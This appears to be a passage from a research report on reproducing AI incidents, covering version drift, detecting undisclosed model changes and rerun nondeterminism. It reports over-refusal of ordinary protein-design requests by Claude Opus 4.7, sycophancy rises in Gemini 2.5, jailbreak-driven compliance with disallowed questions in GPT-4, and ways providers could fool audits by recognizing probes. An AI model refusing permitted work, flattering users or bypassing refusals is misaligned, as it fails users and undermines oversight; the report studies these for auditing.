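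The first version of the paper, from July 2023, reported a much larger fall in GPT-4's accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Chen and colleagues had used 500 test numbers, all of them prime. By October they had added 500 composite numbers drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy on the primes still fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but its accuracy on the composites rose from 70.4% to 99.8%. The June version of GPT-4 classified 987 of the 1,000 numbers as composite.

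If a share $\pi$ of the test numbers is prime, GPT-4's accuracy is

$$0.976\,\pi + 0.704\,(1-\pi) \text{ in March}, \qquad 0.024\,\pi + 0.998\,(1-\pi) \text{ in June}.$$

Setting $\pi$, the share of test numbers that are prime, to 1 gives the figures in the first version of the paper, and setting it to 0.5 gives the revised ones. About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. With that share, the March version would score 73% and the June version 89%, so GPT-4 would seem to have improved. The change in an average score can therefore differ in size or even direction depending on which questions are chosen, a problem that doesn't arise when an investigator reruns a single prompt.

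### Changed behaviour, lost capability and named versions

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disagreed with the many readers who took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. They distinguished a model's capability, meaning what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt. Post-training, which developers repeat regularly, can change behaviour a lot while capabilities stay largely the same.

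Narayanan and Kapoor tested all four versions on 500 composite numbers of their own and concluded that the models were mostly guessing. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, which a model might spot from the last digit, so their set was harder than the composites Chen and colleagues later added. This probably explains why the March GPT-4 still got 70% of the later set right.

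The programming results also support their argument. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran as programs fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70% over the same period. The code had improved, but a customer's software that ran the replies directly would have broken.

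The study also compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time. This comparison measured the difference between two known versions, so it is not evidence that OpenAI silently changed a model under one name. To detect a silent change, researchers have to test the same model name repeatedly.

The distinction between capability and behaviour makes little difference to a rerun, because an incident is behaviour in response to a particular input. Even if a different prompt would still have produced the March behaviour in June, using it would have changed the situation under investigation.

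It matters more that the study compared named versions. While both snapshots are available, an investigator who knows which one was running can test that one, however much the other differs. But *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* noted that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months. Once the older snapshot is gone, an investigator who tests the newer one instead risks an error as large as the difference between them.

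That error could be large for harmful replies. Given 100 questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June. When Chen and colleagues added a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, GPT-4 answered 78 in March and 31 in June. A rerun on the June version would therefore have failed to reproduce at least 47 of the March answers. GPT-3.5 hardly changed with the same jailbreak, answering 100 in March and 96 in June.

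Some of the difference between two versions is random variation, so a fair comparison also requires comparing repeated runs of the same version. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey. Between March and June, 27% of its opinions changed, while two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%.

A model's score can also stay stable while many of its answers change. On the medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, but 27.9% of its answers were different. The share of changed answers is the relevant figure for someone investigating one harmful reply.

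### Fifty approval decisions on a replacement model

When a host retires a model, it usually recommends another. Groq suggested that users of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B move to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, with a Qwen model as an alternative. Ku and Siddiqui compared the Llama and GPT-OSS models on the same 50 approval cases they had used to study stated reasons, taking each model's majority answer from three runs.

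The replacement reversed 19 of the 50 decisions, or 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 25.9% to 51.8%. Random variation can't explain much of this, because across the four models in the data, the decision varied between the three runs in only 4 of 200 model-case pairs.

The reversals also went mostly in one direction, from approval to decline. GPT-OSS 120B, the replacement, declined 18 of the 23 cases Llama had approved, and approved only one of the 27 Llama had declined. An investigator who reran a case on the replacement to learn why Llama had wrongly approved it would fail to reproduce the approval about four times out of five.

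This evidence has several weaknesses. The comparison was post hoc. Siddiqui had run the models to compare different sizes within each family, and Ku later paired the saved outputs according to Groq's recommendations. The Llama models could write at most 120 tokens and had no reasoning setting, while the GPT-OSS models could write up to 900 and ran at low reasoning effort. These differences may have caused some of the reversals. Llama and GPT-OSS also come from different developers, so they may differ more than successive versions from one developer would.

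Groq's recommended move from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-OSS 20B produced a higher figure, with 32 of 50 decisions reversed (64%). This is weaker evidence because Llama 3.1 8B had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so almost every reversal had to be from approval to refusal. The total therefore mostly reflects how strict GPT-OSS 20B was. It declined 33 cases, so a rule that approved every application would have differed from it 33 times, one more than Llama did.

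### Refusals in models from 2025 and 2026

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compares three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which is closer to the situation of an investigator whose model has been updated. In May 2026, the researchers sent each version 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests were grouped in threes, with the same task but a different target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. The researchers ran each request five times at temperature 0.7 and used three models from other developers to classify which replies were refusals.

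| Target | Opus 4.5 refused | Opus 4.6 refused | Opus 4.7 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human protein | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Dangerous pathogen | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Most tightly controlled | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With each prompt scored by the majority of its five runs, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts on this test. Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more. Of the additional 23, 21 concerned ordinary human proteins.

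The change may have been outside the model itself, for example in a filter. The judges attributed 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this points to a small set of standard refusals, and they interpret their figures as describing everything between the customer and the reply, including any filters. An outsider who reran an incident on Opus 4.7 would get the refusal whether it came from the model or a filter.

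*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of safety behaviour, found that refusals varied less between generations of one model family than between families. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about demographic groups, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.62% for Llama 2 7B to 8.61% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the rate of unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. The audit suggests that one snapshot reasonably represents models with the same post-training lineage. That may be true of a family's general caution, but two versions with similar averages may refuse different prompts. The Opus results also show that a family's refusal rate can jump between neighbouring versions.

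Newer versions can be less cautious than the ones they replace. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models and then their successors on the same 726 adversarial prompts, and had people rate how harmful the replies were. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused less often and produced harmful replies more often than their predecessors, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Mistral's newer Pixtral model produced harmful replies less often than the older one. The sizes of these changes are uncertain, because the paper's stated increases for GPT and Claude do not match its rates for the individual models.

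All of these studies compare models with different names. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) also tracked individual names over time. Every two weeks, they asked models to repeat text from Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and recorded refusals. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. But in August 2025, refusals of material related to Israel rose substantially under the name GPT-4.1, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues note political events around the same dates but do not establish a cause.

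Whether a model is accessed through a chat interface or an API can affect its behaviour as much as its version does. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested whether models would score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. One model refused in all fifteen runs in its chat interface, but the same version scored the statement 25 every time through the API. As with the Claude Code faults, rerunning the prompt through the API would not have reproduced what users saw.

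### Sycophancy from one generation to the next

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight models from three generations of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts that invited flattery or agreement with false or harmful claims. Another model scored each reply from 1 (neutral or appropriately critical) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement). Without any added safety instruction, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell for Gemini 3.0. Averaged over all test conditions, the best Gemini 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43.

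Comparing only the first and last generations would have missed the rise in between. An investigator trying to explain a flattering reply from Gemini 2.5 would have found that the versions before and after it were both less likely to give one.

Keough also tried a short system prompt that told the models to put truth above agreement. It lowered the average score across all eight models from 2.21 to 1.16, a bigger change than between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Using the wrong system prompt could therefore distort a rerun of a sycophancy incident more than using the neighbouring model generation.

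The exact scores warrant caution because Keough worked alone and the main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also the model with the best score. A second judge, a DeepSeek model, largely agreed but was somewhat more lenient. There is stronger evidence for the rise in Gemini 2.5 than for the tie between 2.0 and 3.0, because the rise appeared in all three of the main judge's separate votes, while the tie depends on the score Gemini 3.0 gave itself.

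*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted the sycophancy of many models against their release dates and found only a small, statistically insignificant increase since 2024 (p = 0.136). An investigator could not infer from this that two particular versions behave alike, because Gemini's rise and fall in sycophancy would barely affect such a trend.

### How far a successor can stand in

The most useful figure for a rerun is the share of individual prompts on which two versions gave different answers.

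| Older and newer model | Test | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 141 protein-design requests | 0% |
| GPT-4, March and June 2023 | 340 medical exam questions | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 141 protein-design requests | 16% |
| GPT-3.5, March and June 2023 | 1,506 opinion questions | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B | 50 approval decisions | 38% |
| GPT-4, March and June 2023 | 500 number puzzles | 67.6% |

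The tests differ too much to rank the models by these figures, but the figures show that an investigator can't predict from a version number how much behaviour will differ. No majority decisions on the protein requests changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but 23 changed between 4.6 and the next version. A result on one task also doesn't carry over to another, since GPT-4's two versions mostly agreed on medicine but mostly disagreed on number puzzles.

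A successor is a reasonable stand-in for an old version if someone compared them while both were available and found that they behaved similarly on prompts like the one in the incident, with the same system prompt and access route. For a counterfactual rerun, the two versions must also respond similarly when the detail in question changes. GPT-4's response to the step-by-step instruction shows that versions can differ in this respect. Opus 4.6 met the first condition as a substitute for Opus 4.5 on protein-design requests. Those results don't show whether it would flatter the same users, and none of these studies tested whether deceptive behaviour carries over between versions.

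A close match between two versions on a benchmark probably overstates how well the newer one would reproduce an incident. Developers usually don't know which prompts researchers will compare, but they hear about replies that cause a scandal and try to fix them. The prompt from a well-known incident is therefore among the most likely to get a different answer from the next version.

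## Detecting an undisclosed change from outside

Before rerunning an incident, an investigator needs to know whether the system behind the model name has changed since it occurred. If the provider has announced nothing, an outsider can only send requests and study the replies. An unchanged model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so the outsider has to collect many replies from each date and work out whether one unchanged system could plausibly have produced both sets.

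Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ on the first date, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the probability on the second. The hypotheses are

$$H_0: P(y\mid x) = Q(y\mid x) \text{ for every test prompt and reply}, \qquad H_1: P(y\mid x) \neq Q(y\mid x) \text{ for at least one}.$$

The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if $H_0$ is true. A tester who reports a change whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm in about 5% of the comparisons where nothing has changed. That rate may be acceptable for a single comparison, but hourly comparisons of an unchanged model would produce about 438 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter threshold. A test's power is the share of real changes it catches.

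### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of the replies. In their main test, the model continues 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles. The tester collects about ten replies per prompt from each of the two sources being compared, at temperature 1, and cuts them off at 50 tokens. The tester then compares pairs of replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token.

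If nothing has changed, an old reply should resemble a new one as much as two old replies resemble each other. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, measures any shortfall:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $k$ is the number of matching positions, $y$ and $y'$ are two old replies, and $z$ and $z'$ are two new ones. Suppose two old replies match at 12 positions on average, two new replies also match at 12, and an old and a new reply match at only 8. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8. To find out whether 8 is unusually large, the tester can run a permutation test, which means repeatedly mixing the old and new replies, splitting them at random into two groups and recalculating the statistic. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give 8 or more.

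In simulations, the method had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small dataset) with one pass over 1,000 examples, the method detected the change more than half the time, even if they had trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia. Detecting a change with unrelated text is useful because an outsider seldom knows which behaviour a provider meant to change.

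In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (each a model served by a particular provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that did not match those from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Those audits compared each host with the published weights at one point in time. Outsiders have no weights for a closed model such as GPT-4o, so they have to use an earlier sample from the same API as the reference. Some alternative methods can't use an earlier sample this way. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires the tester to run the reference model locally, typically generating 100 local replies for each API reply.

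### Tracking log probabilities

A reply shows only which tokens the system happened to pick, but some APIs can return log probabilities as well. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect changes from a single token of output:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. Depending on the provider, the API returns between 5 and 20 of them.
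2. Repeat the request until there are $N$ responses from each date. Repetition is necessary because the values fluctuate slightly even on a fixed version.
3. If a token is listed in some responses but missing from another, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response. The missing token cannot have been more likely than that.
4. Average each token's log probability on each date, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
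5. Average these differences over all $n$ tokens to get the statistic $S$, then find its p-value with a permutation test.

Writing $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ for the average log probability of token $i$ on the two dates, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

Here is an invented example with two tokens and four responses from each date.

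| Token | First date | Average | Second date | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50, −0.54, −0.51, −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.70, −0.74, −0.71, −0.73 | −0.72 | 0.20 |
| "I" | −1.40, −1.36, −1.39, −1.37 | −1.38 | −1.10, −1.06, −1.09, −1.07 | −1.08 | 0.30 |

The statistic is (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Only the true division and its mirror image give a value as high as 0.25, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. With three responses from each date, there would be only 20 divisions, so the p-value could not fall below 0.10 however large the change.

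In this example, the probability of "The" fell from about 59% to 49%. A tester who could see only the chosen token would need more than 300 requests on each date to detect that fall reliably.

Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, which they made by fine-tuning the models, deleting weights or adding random noise. They compared it with model equality testing and with repeated scoring on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a comparison involving a real change scores higher than one involving no change. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

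| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the advantage of log probability tracking over the algebra questions in average accuracy is uncertain. Its lower cost is clear, and it was also better at catching very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions needed a deletion of one in 16 and model equality testing needed a deletion of half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that alters the weights far less. The benchmark contained only changes to weights, so these figures do not show how well the methods detect a new system prompt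 or safety classifier.

The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach, or 23%. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, lists OpenAI's Responses API and Google's Gemini API among the services with documented support for log probabilities, although not all of OpenAI's models support them.

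### Border inputs

A tester who can't see log probabilities can still detect tiny changes by choosing prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues call these prompts border inputs and their method B3IT in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

A model gives each candidate token a raw score, and the system divides the scores by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. With two candidates, A and B, the probability of A is

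$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T}},$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the raw scores. Suppose the two are tied and a small update raises A's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of A moves from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At temperature 0.001, it jumps from 50% to 99.995%, and a model that used to alternate between A and B now picks A practically every time.

If A had already led by 2 points, the model would have chosen it at low temperature both before and after the update, so the change would have been invisible. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from almost any small change to the weights grows without limit relative to the noise if the top tokens are tied, and vanishes if they are not.

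Although exact ties should almost never occur in theory, many prompts behave as though the top tokens were tied, because computers round the scores and the serving process adds some randomness. To find these prompts, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples each of these border inputs 50 times as a baseline. Each later check takes only 15 requests, three for each of five border inputs.

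The five prompts matter because three identical answers to one prompt prove little. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two tokens, it will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

On an extended version of the earlier benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Its closest competitor among methods that use only the text of the replies was a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, which reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

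Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 78% with more effort. They had selected cheap endpoints, so the result is weak evidence about expensive flagship models. The search also failed where a host hid the model's reasoning, as Amazon's Bedrock did for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, because they could not see the first token.

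For continuous monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used an earlier list of endpoints. They checked 53 of them once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, which has twice as many parameters. Customers who didn't read the changelog could have kept using the old name without realizing that a different model was answering.

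### Four months of hourly monitoring

The largest body of field evidence comes from log probability tracking. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints at ten providers. They collected over 1.7 million responses and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Total tracking time (endpoint-years) | Changes per endpoint per year |
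|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Nobody outside the providers knows when the systems changed, so Chauvin and colleagues could not check these results against the actual dates. They compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24 and, to avoid false alarms, reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means the listed tokens typically became about 2.7 times more or less likely. They would therefore have missed the shift of 0.25 in the invented example, as well as an update that a provider phased in slowly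 over several weeks.

The true number of changes is therefore probably higher than 37, although some of those 37 may have been trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about changes the team had detected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

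Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is partly because such models made up most of the sample, but they also changed more often. Endpoints at Azure, xAI and OpenAI averaged about 0.3 changes per year, compared with about 1.1 at the other seven hosts. Publishing a model's weights evidently does little to keep hosted copies constant.

Finding no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI. But if changes occur independently, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year, and the strict threshold would have hidden smaller changes. The evidence from OpenAI's own metadata is less clear. Its older API returns a field called `system_fingerprint`, which is supposed to identify the serving configuration behind each response. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*,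 collected 69,600 of these values between March and May 2026 while keeping the prompt, account and settings fixed. The snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` returned 129 different values, and the most common appeared in only about 10% of responses.

Chauvin and colleagues had found no change in that snapshot between June and December 2025. The studies cover different months, but their results are compatible. OpenAI may rotate a pinned model among many configurations that produce nearly the same probabilities. OpenAI does not explain precisely what the field covers, has marked it as deprecated, and has left it out of the newer Responses API.

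Stability also varies between hosts of the same model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) monitored a September 2025 version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 at several providers. In November 2025 it detected no change at Moonshot, while nearly every new check at DeepInfra raised an alarm. Some pinned versions therefore look stable for months while others change without notice, and a customer cannot tell from the name which kind they are using.

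### Limits for an incident investigation

All these methods need a record from before the change. Someone who starts monitoring after an incident can detect later changes, but not whether the system had already changed. Daily samples from `chatgpt-4o-latest` in April 2025, for example, would probably have shown whether developers received the flattering version of GPT-4o.

For open-weight models, the published weights can replace part of the missing baseline, as they did in the Llama audits, but they don't show how a host was serving the model on the day of the incident.

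If a baseline exists, it can date a change to within a day or so. An investigator who finds no change between the incident and the rerun has better grounds for treating the two systems as the same. An alarm in that period is harder to interpret because it doesn't show what changed. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Such a switch might have little effect on a rerun, but it can set off the same alarm as a change in post-training, which could have a large effect.

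*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in auditing resellers of model access. The paper's test compares how often a model picks each option when told to make a random choice, such as a number or colour. The test needs only 250 requests, but for some models a minor configuration change made it report a mismatch even though the model was the same.

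Another kind of test is designed to ignore such changes. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask a model about facts so obscure that it barely knows them, and look for answers it repeats consistently, including wrong ones. Another model is unlikely to make the same mistakes. Across 16 commercial endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions a reseller might profitably have made, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. It also flagged 7 of 28 real reseller endpoints.

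An investigator could combine log probability tracking with questions about obscure facts. If the tracking detects a change but the model's answers still match its earlier ones, the provider has probably kept the same base model and changed another part of the system. It may also have done a light round of post-training, which can change a model's manner but leave its factual errors in place.

A test that finds no change is limited evidence that nothing changed, because it covers only the prompts in the test. If an API had a routing rule like the one OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in October 2025 for conversations with signs of acute distress, a probe consisting of the letter "x" would not trigger it. The probe would also miss a safety classifier that reacts only to certain subjects and, if it checks only the first token of each reply, a change that shortens replies without altering that token.

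Hourly monitoring can also miss faults that affect few requests, such as Anthropic's routing error in its first weeks, because one bad response barely changes the daily average.

Chauvin and colleagues noticed that many endpoints behave differently at temperature zero than at temperatures just above it, perhaps because the serving software treats zero as a special case. A border-input check run at zero might therefore miss a fault that affects ordinary users, or detect one they never encounter.

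Outsiders mostly can't monitor consumer chat products for undisclosed changes. ChatGPT's app doesn't offer log probabilities or a temperature setting. A tester could paste in the same questions every day from a fresh account and compare the replies, but providers' terms of service often restrict automated testing. Monitoring the API is easier but doesn't cover the app's system prompt, memory and routing. Even through the API, GPT-6 Astra provides no log probabilities, which rules out log probability tracking, and its fixed temperature makes border inputs impractical. Tests that use only ordinary replies still work. Fang and colleagues put the cost of one audit of Astra at about $0.67, excluding the cost of building the reference set.

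Providers can also obstruct the probes, intentionally or not. On 24 September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had begun to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This made one-token monitoring more expensive on that route. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the probes and send only those to the old version. Ristea and Mavroudis add that it could tune a new version until its answers to the known test questions matched the old version's. Chauvin and colleagues think the resulting inconsistencies might show up elsewhere and that discovery would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

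A provider can easily recognize an hourly request consisting of the letter "x", so Fang and colleagues generate fresh questions that look like ordinary traffic. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a cryptographic solution for fairness audits. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of possible questions, and the auditor retrieves the answers to some of them without revealing which. The provider can't tailor its answers to the chosen questions, but it has to agree to take part.

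## What reruns show on the same version and on a later one

If a developer logged a dated model name with every request and the provider still serves that snapshot, an investigator can send it the logged conversation again. Outsiders rarely have better conditions for a rerun, but the reply will probably still differ from the original.

### Why one snapshot gives different replies

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the serving software normally draws tokens at random. A chatbot that praises a distressed user in 12% of its replies may do so on Monday and not on Tuesday, even if nobody has changed anything.

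Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, changes the system under investigation. If the incident happened at temperature 1 and the harmful reply began with a token that had a 12% chance, a rerun at temperature zero would almost always choose a more likely token instead. The investigator might then wrongly conclude that the snapshot could not have produced the reply.

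Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical text. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

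The differences come from rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The programs on a server's graphics processors (GPUs) split up long sums differently depending on how many users' requests are in the batch. The resulting errors are usually harmless, but if two tokens are almost tied, an error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply continues from different text.

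Thinking Machines Lab found that a server gives exactly the same results when it processes exactly the same batch of requests twice, so reruns can differ because the batch varies. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, an explanation the lab found incomplete. An investigator can't recreate the batch from the time of the incident, because it depended on what other users were asking.

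Changing the hardware can also change a model's answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. In one example, the most likely next word was "know" on one setup (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") but "have" on another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"). Reasoning models were the least stable because their long answers give small errors more chances to affect the result. The variation almost disappeared when the researchers did the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

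Rerunning a prompt can itself introduce a difference. Hosts often store the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when the same text arrives again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that this can change the answer even when the server handles one request at a time. An investigator who sends the same long conversation 200 times may therefore get one reply computed from scratch and 199 that reuse the stored computation.

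Some APIs accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says a fixed seed gives only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, warns that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and the `system_fingerprint` both match. A user's forum post, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, notes that OpenAI has marked the seed parameter as deprecated in the older API and left it out of the Responses API. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject any temperature other than the default.

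### What deterministic inference changes

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draws but not the rounding errors. To remove the effect of server load, the host needs batch-invariant inference, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

It also makes the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in the open-source serving program SGLang and added a per-request seed that makes replies repeatable above temperature zero. On a shared server, one deterministic request can slow everyone else's. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in throughput and suggests this may be why hosts use the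 technique mainly for debugging and verification. The paper proposes generating text in the ordinary way, checking it against a deterministic calculation, and going back if the two disagree. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to a constant shape.

An investigator with a few thousand prompts to run can tolerate a 34% slowdown, but Thinking Machines Lab warns that the results of deterministic inference can still change with the GPU or the software version. Anyone who runs archived weights years later may have to use different GPUs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) got results that matched to the last bit on three types of NVIDIA GPU in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, though only for the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic.

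Even perfectly repeatable reruns reproduce the original transcript only if the provider was already using deterministic inference at the time of the incident and kept the seed. Otherwise, the investigator gets the same reply on every rerun, but it may not be the one the user saw.

Repeated deterministic runs don't give an incident rate, because a thousand identical replies from one seed count as a single observation. To estimate the rate, the investigator has to use the original temperature and a different seed for each run.

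*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) asks which parts of a system need to be deterministic to satisfy a given governance requirement. Probably none need to be for a counterfactual rerun, because the investigator compares rates rather than transcripts.

### How many runs an investigator needs

Suppose the investigator runs the original prompt $n$ times and never sees the behaviour. The true rate could still be above zero. A Wilson interval gives a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed count, and it works better than the usual textbook formula when the count is small. With no occurrences in $n$ runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is

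$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Ku and Siddiqui calculate that 30 clean runs leave an upper bound of about 11.35% on the rate of misbehavior. A system that misbehaves in 5% of runs would still produce 30 clean runs about a fifth of the time. It takes 157 clean runs to bring the bound below 2.4%.

An investigator planning a test can also start from a rate and ask how many runs it would take to see the behaviour. If the rate is $p$, the chance of at least one occurrence in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For that chance to reach 95%,

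$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

A behaviour with a 1% rate needs 299 runs, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 needs 29,956.

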